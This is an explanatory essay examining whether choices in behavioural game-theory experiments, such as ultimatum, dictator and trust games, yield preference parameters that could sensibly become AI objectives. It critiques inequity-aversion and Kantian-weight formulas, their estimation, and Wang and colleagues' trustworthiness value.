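# Whether behavioural game-theory experiments measure values that can be given to machines as objectives

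## The games, and what it would mean to take a machine's objective from them

Behavioural game theory is the experimental study of how people play games of strategy, usually in a laboratory and for real money. Its experiments show that many people give up some of that money to share with strangers, cooperate with them or punish them. Some researchers have proposed measuring this departure from self-interest and making it part of the objective of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Wang, Wan and Wang (2018), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, claimed to be the first to offer such a measure as a way to control the ethics of an AI system.

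Games appeal as a source of machine objectives partly because they produce numbers. Anyone who builds a system that acts among people has to specify what it should aim at, and statements of principle are hard to compute with. Choices in a game have a price that an economist can use. Someone who rejects a lopsided split, for example, might give up two dollars to do so. It takes longer to explain whether that figure measures a value and whether a machine should then pursue it, and the explanation starts with the rules of the games.

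### The games

Five games recur in this work. For each, theorists begin with a player who cares only about his or her own earnings and expects everyone else to be the same. When the players take turns, theorists find this player's best move by working backwards from the last decision.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; if not, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, since a cent is better than nothing, so a self-interested proposer offers a cent. A responder could threaten to refuse anything under $4, and a proposer who believed the threat would offer $4, but theorists discard this outcome because a self-interested responder would lose money by carrying out the threat. In experiments, the first of which Werner Güth published with two students in 1982,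 people play quite differently. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20%.

The dictator game removes the responder's veto. One player decides how much of the $10 to give to a second, and a self-interested dictator keeps all of it. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites Engel's findings that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum.

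In the trust game the first player can make the total larger, at some risk. Croson and Buchan (1999), in *Gender and Culture*, describe the standard version, in which each player starts with $10 and the first may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends. Suppose she sends $5. The second player now holds $25, and if he returns $7.50 she ends with $12.50 and he with $17.50, so both have gained. But a self-interested second player returns nothing, and a self-interested first player, seeing this coming, sends nothing. In the original experiment of 1995, which Croson and Buchan summarise, 30 of 32 first players sent money. They sent $5.16 on average, and the average return was $4.66, so trusting did not quite pay. (Other versions have the first player hand over the decision itself: she either takes a safe sum for each of them or lets the second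 player choose between sharing a larger total and keeping it.)

The public-goods game has the same tension with more players. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used a version in which four players each receive 20 money units, worth about five euro cents apiece, and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each put in, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit he contributes. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 units. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute all of theirs, he ends with 44 and they end with 24. A self-interested player contributes nothing, and a group of such players stays at 20 each. *Aging and wisdom* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 27 experiments, in which players contributed an average of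 37.7% of what they had. That average does not show how contributions change over repeated rounds. In *Genetic Susceptibility for Individual Cooperation Preferences*, they began at about half the endowment and fell steadily over ten rounds. Many experimenters add a stage in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings, which a self-interested player would never do in the last round.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case with only two moves, cooperate and defect. With one common set of payoffs, in dollars, two cooperators earn $3 each, two defectors earn $1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns $5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and earn $1 each, although they would have earned $3 each by cooperating. According to the summary in *Benchmarking large language model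 agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), people who play the game repeatedly cooperate part of the time, cooperate less as the rounds go by, and defect more in the final round.

Contributing to a pot or cooperating in a dilemma makes the total larger, so a wish to see less money wasted can explain either choice. In the ultimatum game, however, a responder who rejects an offer makes the total smaller. Güth and Kocher describe such responders as people who "burn money", and argue that their behaviour is the harder challenge to the assumption that everyone maximises his or her own payoff. For the same reason, rejected offers are a good test of what an observer can learn from a choice.

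### What a rejected two dollars reveals

A responder who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 has chosen an outcome in which both players get nothing over one in which she gets $2 and the proposer gets $8. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the ranking they infer from such a choice, without considering what she says about it.

The ranking is also a social preference, meaning it depends on other people's payoffs as well as one's own. If only her own money mattered to her, she would have taken the $2. Some writers use the term more widely. The introductory text *Social preferences*, for example, includes concern for one's reputation and for other people's intentions. The wider usage covers more of what happens in experiments, but it gives the same name to wanting the other player to have money and wanting not to look mean, which are rather different preferences to copy into a machine.

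If asked about it the next day, the responder may say that she would do it again and that nobody should put up with a split like that. In that case she holds a normative value, a standard that she thinks should guide conduct, and her conduct happened to meet it. Or she may say that she lost her temper and cost two people money for no good reason, in which case she has a revealed preference that she does not approve of. Either way, the experimenter records that she rejected an offer of $2.

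Some evidence suggests that the second answer could be right. Wei, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, had about a hundred volunteers respond to a series of offers. The volunteers accepted 93% of the offers that gave them at least as much as the proposer, and 50% of those that gave them less. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much an automatic preference for fairness and a more deliberate self-interest had each contributed, and found that people who decided faster showed more of the automatic preference. The correlation was weak (−0.21), and people can endorse their own quick reactions. But if rejection is partly a reflex, it would be rash to assume that every responder would endorse it on reflection.

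A machine's objective, by contrast, is what a designer trains or programs an AI system to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a method that improves a system by trial and error, the designer expresses the objective as a reward function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome. A firm building a bargaining agent could write a reward function that scores "nothing for either side" above "$2 for us and $8 for them". The agent would then refuse the $2, and its owner would lose that money. Someone could think the responder was right to reject the offer and still not want software to do the same when their own money is at stake.

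### Four steps from a choice to an objective

The proposal to take a machine's objective from game results works only if all of these ideas are consistent with one another. The inference can be written as four steps.

1. From a choice to an estimated preference. The researcher assumes a formula for what players care about and finds the numbers in it that best fit their choices.
2. From a preference in the game to preferences elsewhere and in other people. The researcher assumes that the numbers describe more than these players on this afternoon.
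3. From a preference to a value. The researcher assumes that what people are disposed to do is what they hold to be right, or at least a good guide to it.
4. From a value to a machine objective. The researcher assumes that a standard for people is also the right thing for a machine to pursue.

A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 in the ultimatum game may be fair-minded, or may be greedy and understand her responders. Güth and Kocher point out that real responders reject low offers so often that offering about 40% or half earns a proposer the most money. The choice alone therefore does not determine which preference to write down as a machine's objective. The dictator game helps here because dictators have no rejection to fear, and their gifts are smaller on average than ultimatum offers. Experimenters can also hide players' identities. Croson and Buchan had assistants carry the money between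 rooms in envelopes, so that neither the other player nor the experimenter recording the sums knew who had sent what. They took the generosity that remained as a sign of real tendencies rather than an effort to make an impression.

Even a correct estimate may apply only to the situation in which the researcher made it. Cochard and Flage pooled 33 studies that compared dividing a gain with dividing a loss. In a typical design, the players either split $10 or start with $10 each and split a loss of $10, so the possible final amounts are the same. Dictators were more generous when they shared losses. The effect was small, but a fixed preference over final payoffs would not produce it, because only the description and starting point changed. Results also differ between societies, so a designer would have to choose whose to use.

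The responder with second thoughts calls into question the step from preference to value, and better measurement will not help with it. A researcher could know to the cent what she would give up to deny a greedy proposer his $8, and still not know whether she approves of doing so. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining "human value" as whatever drives decisions in the game away from the fully rational ones. They are free to define the term that way, but spite drives decisions away from self-interest just as kindness does, so under this definition it is equally a human value.

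People seem to apply different standards to themselves and to their machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator and ultimatum games to compare what people consider appropriate for a human and for a large language model (an AI system trained on text, of the kind behind chatbots) acting on someone's behalf, and found that the norms differed. So even if a responder fully endorses her own rejection of an offer, that does not settle how her software should respond to the same offer.

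### Source, vocabulary and test

Researchers apply these games to AI in three ways, not all of which involve the four-step inference. The three are easy to confuse because they use the same games and often the same formulas.

One way to use the games is to extract a number from human players' choices and give it to a machine as its objective. Wang and colleagues propose doing this with data from the trust game. This use requires all four steps.

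Another use of the games is to draw on the precise formulas that behavioural economists have written for self-interest, fairness and moral concern. A designer can pick one because it specifies exactly what she wants a system to do. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on two such formulas. One describes *homo economicus*, who maximises his own payoff. The other describes *homo moralis*, who also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as he does. Lu and colleagues computed the best choices under each formula and trained the model on those, so the training examples contained no human play.

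A designer who works this way can skip the first two steps, and the third as well, provided she has some other reason for choosing her formula. Lu and colleagues call their formulas "normative", meaning that they set the target for the agent's behaviour, which leaves open whether the target is a good one. They also say that the formulas rest on decades of behavioural economics and offer structured predictions of human preferences. If that is meant as a reason why a machine should have these preferences, then human data are again the source of the objective, and the designer has to defend the steps she skipped.

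The remaining use of the games is to test a finished system, wherever its objective came from. Much recent work on language models does this. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) compared how trustworthy 20 models expect others to be with a human benchmark from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the cooperation patterns of models with those of people over repeated rounds.

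Bin Tareaf's study is the most demanding of these, and it suggests how hard such tests are to interpret. He tested twelve models, small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, on five kinds of game. In the public-goods game, eight of the eleven models he could compare contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched people by the end. Listing the two available actions in the opposite order, with the game itself unchanged, cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. He also altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100, so rejecting any smaller offer earned more than accepting it. Only one model adjusted its threshold for accepting offers to match the new payoffs. Another showed a threshold only after the payoffs changed, and it was at the usual human level rather than the level the new payoffs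 justified. A researcher who recorded only the overall share of offers each model rejected would miss this difference. Larger models may well do better.

Human behaviour is the right standard for Bin Tareaf's question, which is whether models can stand in for people in social science. It is much less clearly the right standard for finding out whether a system behaves well. A model that contributed 37.7% of its endowment would match the average in the public-goods meta-analysis, but giving it a good mark for that assumes that the average player contributes the right amount, which again treats a preference as a value. Wang and colleagues do not assume this in their proposed test. They have an algorithm play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against people and judge it by whether the scores it makes possible are fair and efficient. The researchers supply that standard themselves and use the game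 to find out whether the algorithm meets it.

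## How a choice in a game becomes a number

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 has ranked two outcomes, but the ranking alone doesn't put a number on what she cares about. To get one, an economist writes a formula for what players care about, leaves one or two quantities in it unknown, and finds the values that make her choice the best one by that formula. Economists have proposed many such formulas, so the result depends on which one they use as well as on her choice.

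### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them most when they are the ones with less. Economists call this inequity aversion. For a player who receives x dollars while the other player receives y, the formula is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here U is the player's utility, a score for how good she considers the outcome. The expression max(y − x, 0) is the number of dollars by which she is behind, and max(x − y, 0) is the number by which she is ahead; each is zero if she is not. The formula subtracts α (alpha) from her utility for each dollar she is behind and β (beta) for each dollar she is ahead. One can call α envy and β guilt. A player with α and β both at zero cares only about her own money.

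Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 a player would throw away a dollar of her own to be less far ahead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. They also believe that some people have a β below zero and enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because such people would hardly change the results of the games in question. This simplification is reasonable in a theory of games, but less so in a survey of human values.

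Accepting the $2 leaves the responder $6 behind the proposer, so it is worth 2 − 6α to her. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. She rejects if α is greater than 1/3.

The same reasoning works for any share s of the sum below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). She accepts if this is at least zero, which means

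s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1 she rejects any offer below a third of the sum. However large α becomes, this threshold stays below one half. α can also be read as a price, because a player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. At α = 1/3 that is $4, the rate in the example, where she gives up $2 and the proposer loses $8.

A dictator who gives away a share s of up to one half keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so her utility is (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s). Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to her. If β is greater than 1/2, she gives until the shares are equal and stops there because giving more would put her behind. If β is less than 1/2, she keeps everything.

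In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half, and the remaining 60% gave something in between, which the formula predicts only if β is exactly 1/2. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute the prediction, and attribute the failure to the formula's linearity. If the pain of being ahead grew faster than the gap, a dictator would give until the remaining gap bothered her too little to give more. By contrast, each further dollar of being behind seems to hurt less than the one before, which a single α cannot describe. Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008) found this in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, by fitting a more flexible formula to ultimatum games played by a large representative sample of the Dutch population.

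### Where the 1999 numbers came from

Even if the formula is right, a choice usually only narrows α or β to a range. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 and accepts $3 has an α between 1/3 and 3/4. Fehr and Schmidt used such ranges from many published ultimatum experiments to define a population of four types. In three later papers on contracts, they used two types instead. The thresholds and dictator choices below follow from the formula.

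| α (envy) | β (guilt) | Share of people, 1999 | Share of people, later papers | Smallest share accepted | As dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 60% | anything | keeps all |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | – | 25% | keeps all |
| 1 | 0.6 | 30% | – | 33% | splits equally |
| 2 | 0.6 | – | 40% | 40% | splits equally |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10% | – | 44% | splits equally |

The values of α come from responders. Some people reject offers even slightly below half, so Fehr and Schmidt gave 10% of the population an α of 4. The values of β come from proposers, and these are harder to infer, because even a proposer with no guilt makes a decent offer. Against the four types of responder that Fehr and Schmidt used in 1999, he does best by offering a third. Nine responders in ten accept, so he keeps 60% of the sum on average. If he offered 44%, everyone would accept and he would keep 56%. An equal split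 is more informative, since only a proposer with a β above 1/2 prefers it. About 40% of proposers split equally, and Fehr and Schmidt gave them a β of 0.6.

A β of 0.55 or 0.9 would have fitted the ultimatum offers just as well as 0.6, but the choice affects what the model predicts in other games. Suppose each unit a player contributes in a public-goods game returns 0.4 of a unit to him. When everyone else contributes in full, a player who holds back one unit gains 0.6 and moves one unit ahead of each of the others, so he contributes willingly only if his β is at least 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would contain the mix of players needed to sustain full cooperation when players can punish one another. They judged this roughly consistent with an experiment in which about 80% cooperated fully. If they had used a β of 0.55 instead of 0.6, no group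 would have met their condition.

The choice of numbers led to a long and bad-tempered dispute. It began when the economist Shaked (2005) emailed a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, to more than 300 game theorists. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, then used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimenters "could profit from tightening up our act". They objected that Fehr and Schmidt presented the 1999 distribution as if the ultimatum data had determined it, then changed it to explain new data.

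Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to estimate anything. They had chosen a distribution consistent with the ultimatum evidence, knowing there were many degrees of freedom in the choice. They had described the exercise at the time as a rather crude first test. They went from four types to two because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four, and they kept the same two types in all three papers. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked, in a rejoinder also called *Experimental Economics*, answered that neither reply had challenged any of their factual statements, and that the only question was whether Fehr and Schmidt's way of proceeding was scientific.

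How much the dispute matters depends on what the numbers are for. Some of the best results in the 1999 paper don't need them. For instance, Fehr and Schmidt prove that when several proposers compete for one responder, the responder ends up with the whole sum whatever anyone's α and β, which explains why people who care about fairness can look selfish in a market. But someone who wants to install a β in a machine needs the number itself, and for that purpose the reply is more damaging than the attack. If Fehr and Schmidt picked one distribution among many that fit, their figures are illustrations, and the share of people with no envy or guilt could double from 30% to 60% between papers to simplify the algebra.

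### The Kantian weight

Envy and guilt both concern how the money ends up divided. *Homo moralis*, whose formula the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013, has a different concern:

U = (1 − κ) · (her payoff, given what she expects the other to do) + κ · (her payoff if the other did the same as she does)

The Kantian weight κ (kappa) runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a player is purely self-interested, and at 1 she ignores what the other player will actually do. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

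Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and the other player nothing. *Homo moralis* gives weight κ to what she would earn if both players made her choice, and 1 − κ to what she actually earns. If she is sure the other player will defect, defecting is worth 1 to her. Cooperating would earn her $3 if both did it but actually earns her nothing, so it is worth 3κ, and she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. An inequity-averse player would never cooperate here, since she would lose a dollar and fall $5 behind. If *homo moralis* is instead sure the other player will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ. She now needs a κ above 1/2 to cooperate, because defecting earns her $2 more than cooperating, rather than $1 more.

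To tell this motive apart from guilt, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 short games, including trust games, ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Each person decided what to do in both roles, so that "the other does the same" had a definite meaning even when the roles differed. In one trust game, the first mover can take a safe 30 points for each player or trust the second, who either keeps 90 and leaves 10 or shares so that both get R points. Consider a first mover who expects the other to keep the 90, although she would share in the other's place. R affects whether she trusts if she has a Kantian weight κ, but not if she cares only about how the points end up divided, because she does not expect the other to share. Under the condition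 that Van Leeuwen and Alger derive, and leaving envy aside, she trusts at R = 50 only if κ is at least 1/3, and at R = 70 only if it is at least 1/5. People who start trusting when R goes up, while still expecting betrayal, therefore give some evidence of κ.

The two kinds of motive can lead to opposite choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger calculate that a player with a κ of 0.2 and no envy or guilt would propose unequal splits in their ultimatum games and accept every offer. Someone equally likely to be on either side of the split gets the same amount on average from 80–20 as from 50–50, whereas a rejection loses nearly all the money. So a bargaining agent with this Kantian weight would accept the $2 out of $10, while one with an α above 1/3 would reject it.

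### Fitting the numbers to choices

People are not perfectly consistent, and a responder may reject $3 in one round and accept it in the next. A formula that allows only the best choice would count one of these as impossible. Statisticians therefore add some randomness. Under the usual assumption, which economists call the logit rule and computer scientists call softmax, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

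P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)/λ))

The noise parameter λ (lambda) measures how erratic the player's choices are. When λ is near zero, she almost always picks the option with the higher utility, and when it is very high, she picks each option about half the time.

With λ = 1, accepting the $2 offer is worth −1 to her if α is 0.5, and the probability that she rejects it is 73%. If α is 0.2, accepting is worth 0.8 and the probability of rejection is 31%. A rejection is therefore evidence for the higher α. The researcher multiplies the probabilities of all her choices, and a computer searches for the values of α, β and λ that make the product largest. This method is called maximum likelihood. It needs some choices that favour a higher α and some that favour a lower one, because with a single rejection alone the best-fitting α would be infinite. It needs no other information about the player,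 so researchers can apply it to a language model's choices as easily as to a person's.

An even offer may come from fear of rejection, so the statistician also needs to know what first movers expected the other player to do. Bellemare and colleagues asked their proposers how likely they thought different responses were and used the answers in the estimation. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked players to predict other people's decisions and paid them for accuracy.

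Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted a single set of numbers to 112 of their 136 players and obtained an α of 0.16, a β of 0.24 and a κ of 0.10. They left out the other 24 because those players' individual estimates were so extreme that the formula did not seem to describe them. The standard error on β was 0.03, so the estimate looks precise.

That precision depends on the assumption that a player values 80 points exactly twice as much as 40. Van Leeuwen and Alger also tried a version in which extra points matter less the more a player has, so that players avoid risk. The estimate of β fell from 0.24 to −0.01 and κ doubled to 0.20. The estimate of guilt changes because, in the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers an equal split gets a sure 50 points, while one who asks for more may be refused and end with 10. A statistician who assumes that players do not mind risk has to attribute the equal split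 to guilt, although part of it may be caution. The version with risk aversion fitted the choices better, and a separate lottery task classed 83% of the players as risk-averse. So the average player in this experiment is estimated to feel a fair amount of guilt or none, depending on how players are assumed to value points. The standard error of 0.03 does not include this uncertainty, since it only measures how far the estimate would vary if the formula were correct.

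### Choosing among 476 formulas

One response is to use the data to choose the formula as well. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 476 candidate utility functions, which they describe as the largest such comparison so far. The candidates differed, for example, in whether they included altruism, whether they treated envy and guilt separately, and whether they gave large payoffs more than proportional weight.

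The games were dictator games with only two options. In one experiment, 83 students predicted the choices of four computer characters with fixed preferences. In the other, 73 students played one another in small groups, and the computer drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5 points. In an ordinary dictator game, every dollar that a better-off dictator gives away both helps the other person and narrows the gap, so altruism looks the same as guilt about having more. Random payoffs can separate helping from comparing by producing choices such as 3 points each or 3 for oneself and 5 for the other, where an altruist picks the second option and an envious person picks the first.

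The winning function has seven parameters. It includes a weight on the other person's payoff, separate from envy and guilt, and raises payoffs to a power. Stanley and colleagues found that players, on average, weighted their own points about three times as heavily as the other person's. About 27% put a negative weight on the other person's points, meaning they preferred others to have less. If that is even roughly right, the people Fehr and Schmidt set aside for convenience may be too numerous to ignore in a machine built from the average player.

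Stanley and colleagues ranked the functions by how well they accounted for participants' predictions of other people's choices. The winning seven-parameter function therefore best describes what people think motivates others, which may differ from what actually motivates them. The difference may be small. In the trust games of Van Leeuwen and Alger, second movers shared 33% of the time, and players on average expected 28%. Still, the function has not been shown to be the best description of people's own preferences. The students also earned course credit instead of money, and those who played one another had eight seconds for each response. About 16% had a negative estimated weight on their own points, which for some of them seems more likely to reflect haste than a wish to have fewer points. A better fit to these games also cannot show whether the numbers predict what the same people do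 elsewhere.

### What an average hides

A designer who has settled on the Fehr–Schmidt formula and measured everyone's β without error still has to turn many people's numbers into one. She might take the mean. In the two-type population from the later contract papers, 60% of people have a β of 0 and 40% have a β of 0.6, so the mean is 0.24. A dictator shares only if β is above 1/2, so a machine with a β of 0.24 always keeps everything, although 40% of the people it is supposed to represent would split equally.

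Averaging α, the envy parameter, gives an equally odd result. In the same population, 60% have an α of 0 and accept any offer, and 40% have an α of 2 and reject anything below 40%. The mean α is 0.8, which means rejecting offers below 31%. A machine with that α would behave like nobody in the population. It would reject an offer of 25%, which the 60% would accept, and accept an offer of 35%, which the 40% would reject.

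Van Leeuwen and Alger's estimate was 0.24 when they gave all their players a single β. Allowing two types improved the statistical fit a good deal, with a β of 0.35 for about 62% of players and 0.00 for about 38%. With three types, the estimates were 0.27, 0.47 and 0.00. The Kantian weight varied much less, staying between 0.09 and 0.15 in every group, so an average of it would be less misleading.

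A designer can avoid using the average by giving the machine the numbers of one type, but then she has to choose which people it should resemble. She can also have the machine act as a type drawn at random, with each type's probability equal to its share of the population, but then whether it treats someone fairly depends on the draw. The estimates don't help her decide whether either option is acceptable.

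### Seven dollars for trustworthiness

Wang and colleagues add an amount K, which they call the Kantian value of an action, to that action's payoff, rather than using α, β or κ. In their illustration, an AI agent meets a person on a narrow bridge. If the person waits, the agent gains 1 by passing and loses 1 by waiting. If both try to pass, both lose 2. The agent will wait whatever the person does if K for waiting is more than 2, but may pass if K is smaller. Because the size of K determines how the agent behaves, it matters where K comes from.

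Wang and colleagues use a trust game. The first mover either ends the game with $10 for each player or hands the decision to the second mover, who either takes $25 and leaves the first mover $15 or takes all $40. Across three studies, 46 of 98 first movers (47%) handed over the decision, and 31 of the 46 second movers (67%) shared. Self-interested players would have done neither. K1 is the extra value, in dollars, that a first mover gets from trusting, and K2 is the extra value that a second mover gets from being trustworthy.

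To find K1 and K2, Wang and colleagues assume that the observed frequencies form a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If a player in equilibrium sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, the two must be equally good for him, or he would always do the better one. For the first mover this means

10 = 0.67 × 15 + K1

so K1 is about $0. The second mover's equation has her choose between being trustworthy and not before she knows whether the first mover will trust her:

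0.53 × (10 + K2) + 0.47 × (25 + K2) = 0.53 × 10 + 0.47 × 40

The terms in 10 cancel, and K2 = 0.47 × 15, or about $7. That is the paper's value for trustworthiness.

The 0.47 appears in the equation because Wang and colleagues chose to credit the second mover with K2 even when the first mover has ended the game and left her nothing to decide. If she gets the credit only when she shares, the equation becomes 25 + K2 = 40, and K2 is $15. The same choices by the same players therefore give a value of $7 or $15, depending on whether a player counts as trustworthy when she had no chance to share.

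The calculation has stranger consequences, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss. K2 is meant to measure how much second movers care about sharing, so it should depend on how often they share, but in the equation it depends only on how many first movers trusted. If 5 of the 46 second movers had shared instead of 31, the value of trustworthiness would still be $7, and the value of trusting would rise from $0 to about $8. If 10 of the 98 first movers had trusted instead of 46, and two thirds of second movers had still shared, the value of trustworthiness would fall to about $1.50.

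Adding the $7 to a machine's objective would not make it trustworthy either. If a machine moved second, after someone had trusted it, and counted sharing as worth an extra $7, it would compare $32 for sharing with $40 for not sharing. It would keep the $40 every time, whereas two thirds of people shared.

Even the $15 figure assumes that all second movers are alike and value the two options equally. It is more natural to suppose that they differ, in which case the data show only that about two thirds of them value sharing at $15 or more and about one third at $15 or less. Those who shared might value it at $16 or at $1,000, and those who kept the money might not value it at all. The Fehr–Schmidt formula expresses the same cutoff in terms of β. Sharing is worth 25 − 10β and keeping is worth 40 − 40β, so a second mover shares if β is at least 1/2. Under the 1999 distribution, only 40% of people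 would share. About two thirds did, perhaps because some of them were repaying trust, which the formula leaves out because it depends only on final payoffs.

Wang and colleagues use "Utilitarian" for the fully rational choice, by which they mean the self-interested one, and "Kantian" for any departure from it. Under these labels, a machine that takes $40 for its owner and leaves the other person with nothing is acting as a utilitarian. This is confusing because a utilitarian in moral philosophy counts everyone's welfare equally. The second mover's options both total $40, so a utilitarian who only counts dollars is indifferent between them, and one who thinks that money does more good to a person who has less would share. The dollar-counting utilitarian would also want the first mover to trust, because that raises the total from $20 to $40 whatever the second mover does.

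## Whether the choices express concern for others

People may give money in an experiment because they dislike being ahead, because they would lose money otherwise, because they want to look decent, because they think a rule requires it, or because they have misunderstood the game. Someone who fits a β to a dictator's gifts assumes the first reason. The formula yields a β whatever the reason, and different reasons can produce the same β. But they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes, so a machine given the wrong one will eventually do something that the people in the experiment would not have done.

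Experimenters try to distinguish between possible motives by changing one feature of a game, such as who will learn what a player chose, while keeping the monetary payoffs as constant as they can.

### Offers that someone can refuse

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared offers in the ultimatum and dictator games. When they paid the players, offers differed significantly between the two games, and they concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain the results. Doubling the sum made no difference. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, a survey of such experiments, report that the most common offer was half in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse it, and nothing in the dictator game, where he could not.

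A designer who has only the ultimatum offers might attribute them to guilt and assign a β above 1/2 to everyone who offered half. A machine with that β would give half of any sum to someone with no power to refuse, although people most often give such recipients nothing. If she instead identified the motive correctly and copied it, her machine would be generous only to people who can retaliate. Many designers would prefer the first machine, despite the mistake behind it. But they would then be relying on their own view of how to treat powerless people, because the players' choices support the second.

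Refusals are no easier to interpret, because they depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Cooper and Kagel describe a 2005 experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels in which some proposers had only two options: keep 1,800 pesetas and give the responder 200, or the reverse. Responders refused the 1,800–200 split 6% of the time. When proposers could also have offered 1,000 each, responders refused the same split 41% of the time. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder refuses this split if her α, the weight she puts on getting less than the proposer, is above 1/8, whatever else the proposer could have offered. The formula therefore implies that 6% of responders have an α above 1/8 in the first version of the game and 41% do in the second.

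The responders seem to have been judging the proposer as well as the split. Blount had similarly found in 1995 that responders would accept less from a random draw than from a person who stood to gain. A bargaining agent with an α estimated from the ordinary ultimatum game would not make this distinction. It would refuse 200 pesetas from someone who had nothing better to offer, or from a lottery, and so punish people who had done nothing wrong.

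In the trust game, Cox (2004) measured how much of the money returned is a response to being trusted. According to Cooper and Kagel, second players returned $4.94 on average after a first player had sent them money. Cox gave other second players the same amounts himself, paired them with first players who had made no choice, and found that they passed on $2.06. A machine that learned to give away $4.94 as generosity would therefore give someone who had never trusted it more than twice as much as people do. People did still give some money without having been trusted. Cox also let first players send money when second players could not return any, and they sent $3.63, compared with $5.97 in the full game.

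### Looking fair

In a dictator game, the other player cannot refuse the dictator's offer and the dictator has no favour to return, so giving seems to show concern for the other player. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* by letting dictators avoid learning how their choice would affect the other player.

Cooper and Kagel describe a game in which the dictator chose between $6 for herself with $1 for the other player, and $5 for each. They report that 14 of 19 dictators (74%) chose $5 each. In a second version, the dictator saw her own payoffs but not the other player's. A coin toss had decided whether his payoffs were the same as before or whether the $6 option was better for him too. She could find out for free by clicking a button, and he would never learn whether she had clicked. Of 32 dictators, 14 (44%) did not click, and 12 of those 14 took the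 $6. Only 15 of the 32 (47%) clicked and then chose the option that was better for the other player.

A dictator who cares what happens to the other player has good reason to click and see that player's payoff, but one who wants to think of herself as fair has a reason not to, because she can take the $6 and tell herself that it probably did no harm. In another version, two dictators chose at the same time, and the third player got the bad outcome only if both chose it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) notes that each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly in this version, because nobody could blame either one alone. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the hidden-payoff result in a comment on the experiment, after also hiding the players' identities from the experimenters and controlling for other explanations.

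The same motive shows up when dictators can pay for privacy. In an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), dictators first decided how to split $10. They then learned that they could leave with $9, in which case the other person would get nothing and would never hear about the game. A dictator who wanted only money would do better to stay and keep the whole $10, and one who wanted the other person to have some would do better to stay and share. Yet 11 of 40 dictators left, including two who had planned to keep everything. In a later version, the other person would not know where any money came from. Only 1 of 24 dictators left, compared with 9 of 21 in a repeat of the original version. Some of those who stayed still gave, though less on average.

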